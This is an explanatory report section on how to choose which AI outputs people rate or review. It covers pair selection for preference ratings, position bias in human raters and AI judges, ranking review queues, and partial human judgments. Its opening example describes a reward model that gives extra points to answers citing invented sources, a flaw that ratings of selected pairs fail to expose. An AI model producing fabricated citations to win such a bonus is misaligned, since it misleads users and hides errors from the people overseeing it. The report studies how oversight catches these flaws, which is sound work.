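Suppose a reward model has learned to add four points to any answer that cites a source, even if the source doesn't exist. The table shows five answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Cites an invented source | Careful rater's score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | 8 |
| B | Yes | 3 | 7 |
| C | No | 6 | 6 |
| D | No | 5 | 5 |
| E | No | 2 | 2 |

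If raters see only the top two, they compare A with B and usually pick A. The reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning, and would do so even without the bonus, because A and B both get the same four extra points. The ratings therefore can't correct the bonus, however many the developer collects, which makes this another case of selective labels. The ratings also match the reward model's prediction, so the developer may conclude that the model is accurate.

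A rater who read all five answers could put C first. Showing raters random pairs would also help, because a careful rater would contradict the reward model on four of the ten possible pairs (A or B against C or D). A random pair therefore has a 40% chance of exposing the problem. A second reward model without the bonus would disagree with the first on exactly those four pairs, so choosing a pair on which the models disagree would always pick one of them. But if both models were trained on the same ratings, they might share the bonus and agree on every pair.

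Changing the question that raters answer can help even when the outputs they see are poorly selected. For example, if raters score each answer separately and give a 4 to one that the reward model scored 8, the difference reveals the reward model's error.

### Tests of ways to select pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on a common set of prompts. The researchers collected answers from 30 language models, and each method in the table chose one pair of answers per prompt. An AI judge then labelled the better answer in each pair. They used the labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table shows the gains in benchmark scores, where 1 is the maximum score.

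| Pairs chosen | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Two answers likely to be strong (two methods) | 0.224 and 0.230 | 0.023 and 0.016 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (two methods) | 0.312 and 0.339 | 0.127 and 0.120 |

Pairs of strong answers did worse than random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that such answers are often too similar in quality for the reward model to learn much from the label. Uncertain pairs gave the reward model no clear advantage over random ones, because the difference was below 0.02, which the researchers treat as noise on that benchmark. Pairs with a large predicted gap did best, but labeling them would not necessarily correct a flaw like the citation bonus. In the example, the largest gap is between A and E, and a careful rater would prefer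 A, as the reward model already predicts.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether active selection, in which software looks for the most informative pairs, is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts a model is most uncertain about and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The method had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round, though it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), however, reports that a new way of choosing uncertain pairs produced consistently better reward models than existing methods did.

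Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both used AI judges instead of human raters, and their models were small, at most about eight billion parameters. An AI judge may overrate the same flawed outputs as the reward model, so these tests provide little evidence about which way of selecting outputs best lets people correct the reward model.

For preference ratings, the safest design is therefore to draw a fixed share of pairs at random and choose the rest for a large predicted gap or for disagreement between models. The random share shows how often raters contradict the reward model across all its answers. The filter should also be lenient. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large set of preference data that people and AI selected together, acknowledges that filtering with models inevitably introduces biases. It reports better results after relabelling discarded pairs, and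 unsatisfactory results from automatic selection alone.

### Order effects in people and in AI judges

Once the developer has chosen the answers, their positions on the screen can still affect the ratings, much as position affects clicks on search results. The effect on people seems to be small when they compare only a few answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four models side by side and rank them. The software placed the models at random, so each position should have received 25% of the first choices if position had no effect. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant.

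| Who ranked the models | First choices for the first position | First choices for the last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| AI reading the people's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| AI holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

People slightly favoured the last position, while the AI strongly favoured the first. Length was associated with a larger difference in people's choices than position was. When people picked the best opening reply, each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a reply would be chosen. A developer who randomises positions but pairs short answers with long ones may still learn mostly that people like long answers.

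There is little other recent evidence on human raters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions showed a slight bias against the first of four randomly ordered options, picking it 20.9% of the time, but these questions had correct answers and did not ask for preferences. Inconsistent ratings may be a bigger problem than order. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in an earlier dataset, for which Kirk and colleagues' participants had also supplied ratings, received scores across the whole scale.

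AI judges differ in which answer position they favour and how strongly, so a team needs to test its own judge with its own prompt. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges that saw each pair in both orders chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. The effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where an AI ranked five answers and put each position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without position bias.

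### Swapping the positions

The usual way to correct for order effects in AI judges is to show them each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if the same answer wins both times and recording a tie otherwise.

That can turn many verdicts into ties. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of similar length, written for 200 science articles from the Guardian. The judges had to pick a winner. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

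Letting judges answer "equal" did not reliably help. One judge became less consistent, changing 39% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, up from 27%, because it often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues also had judges assess the summaries on four separate criteria. In that setup, having judges write an analysis before each verdict and letting them answer "equal" together reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called most of the others equal both times. The researchers did not test whether the verdicts agreed better with people's preferences.

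Order effects matter even if people make the final choice, because an AI judge that selects answers for raters may keep a good answer when it sees the answers in one order and remove it in the other. If the judge picks a different winner when the answers switch places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, so the pair is a good candidate for human rating. People should also check some consistent verdicts, since a judge can be wrong in both orders.

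Showing one person the same pair twice works less well, because they may remember their first answer. Developers can instead randomise the order for each rater. This balances the effect over many ratings without removing it from any single one. Randomising the order during training does not necessarily remove the effect from an AI evaluator either. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that learned from human preferences with the replies in random order, yet favoured whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. The original test, on which it scored 94.9%, did not reveal this because the preferred reply always came first.

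### Which answers to check before use

When people check answers before use, the obvious approach is to start with those most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider what a review can achieve. They rank answers by

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, h is the harm the error would do and q is the cost of the review. For example, a wrong number that a reviewer can look up in a table has a high c. An answer that needs a long investigation has a low one.

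The researchers tested the formula on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained errors the researchers had planted. Reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144, and each review counted equally toward that limit.

| Order of review | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of wrong answers still exposed after repair |
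|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 216 wrong answers, or 0.600 of the total, must go unreviewed. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both came close to that limit, so reviewers saw almost as many wrong answers under one as under the other. But they saw different ones, and ranking by review value led to about 102 repairs, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk.

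Park and colleagues used no human reviewers, and counted an error as repaired if it was above the cutoff and a fixed rule could correct it from the evidence. Real reviewers would miss some of these errors and might repair others that the rule cannot. The advantage of ranking by review value also depends on the values chosen for c. When the researchers raised both factors in c by 0.2, ranking by review value became slightly worse than ranking by risk, at 0.888 against 0.881.

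### The errors that stayed below the cutoff

The more efficient ranking placed all 60 scope distortions below the cutoff, so it selected none of them. Scope distortions are errors in which an answer claims more than the evidence covers, such as applying a result from one group of patients to everyone. The table shows one run of the experiment, with counts calculated from the published shares.

| Planted error | c × h | Number reviewed |
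|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 56 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 30 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.84 | 13 of 60 |
| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.60 | 45 of 120 |
| Scope distortion | 0.18 | 0 of 60 |

The software had to estimate each answer's risk and type of error, so the number reviewed doesn't exactly follow c × h. But the formula explains why reviewers saw so few scope distortions. Even if the software estimates a 100% risk that an answer has this error, the answer's review value is only 0.18. An answer with a suspected wrong number ranks higher once its risk exceeds 18%. Because the weights are fixed, this would happen in every batch, and users would keep receiving answers that overstate their evidence.

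Park and colleagues gave scope distortions twice the harm score of a wrong number. Ranking by review value instead of risk raised the harm-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed from 0.549 to 0.668, even though the team would have made more repairs.

Which ranking is better depends on what reviewers can do with answers they can't repair. The study's measure of benefit excludes withholding an answer or passing it to an expert. If reviewers could withhold every wrong answer they read, both rankings would protect users from about 40% of the wrong answers, and ranking by risk would prevent more harm. Ranking by review value therefore better suits a team that must release every answer and can correct only some of them.

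Ranking by risk can miss the same kind of error. In a smaller pilot with 200 answers, an AI verifier ranked the answers by risk alone, and all 17 scope distortions still fell below the cutoff.

For checking answers, a ranked queue with some reserved places is a better design than either ranking alone. Suppose a team gives 130 of its 144 reviews to the answers with the highest review value and draws the other 14 at random from the remaining 590. The random reviews would include 1.4 scope distortions on average, with a 78% chance of at least one. Even if none of the 14 led to a repair, the share of wrong answers still exposed would rise from 0.716 to no more than about 0.755, well below the 0.881 for ranking by risk. After finding a few scope distortions, the team could reserve places for answers of that kind or raise their weight. Finding them requires reviewers to recognise overstated claims,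 and the study did not test whether reviewers can do this.

### Asking people for only part of a judgment

A team can also save time by asking people about only some aspects of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues tested this in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided a peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. An AI assessed all ten, and a selection rule chose the aspects for which to use human reviewers' assessments. A statistical model then combined the AI and human assessments to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

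In the simplest version, the value of asking people about one aspect is

(its weight in the final score)² × (variance in people's assessments that the AI's assessments cannot predict)

Suppose clarity has a weight of 3 and an unpredictable variance of 0.01, while originality has a weight of 2 and an unpredictable variance of 0.04. The value of asking about clarity is 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, and the value of asking about originality is 2² × 0.04 = 0.16. The team should ask about originality, even though clarity has more weight, because the AI already predicts people's views on clarity well.

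When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a final score directly, its average error was 1.91 points. A model trained on the AI's ten assessments reduced this to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human assessment reduced it to below 0.55. With two or three of the ten human assessments, predictions using OpenAI's models were as accurate as those using all ten and no AI. Matching that accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a less accurate assessor, took four or five.

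Choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement between the AI and reviewers worked less well, because some of those aspects hardly affect the final score. Choosing different aspects for each paper was also worse than using the same ones for all papers, probably because there was too little data to learn a more complicated rule.

Using 20% to 30% of the human information may still take more than 20% to 30% of the work, because a reviewer asked only about originality still has to read most of the paper. The reviewers in the study wrote complete reviews, and an AI later extracted their views on each aspect. The study therefore doesn't show how much time the method would save, or whether reviewers would give the same assessment if they considered only one aspect.

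The method is also designed to predict reviewers' usual scores, not to find every serious fault. If a team asks only about originality and evidence, an unusual ethical problem may never reach a person, much as scope distortions never reached the top of the review queue. Partial judgments are therefore better suited to rating the general quality of many outputs than to screening. A team that uses them should still get complete human reviews of a random sample.
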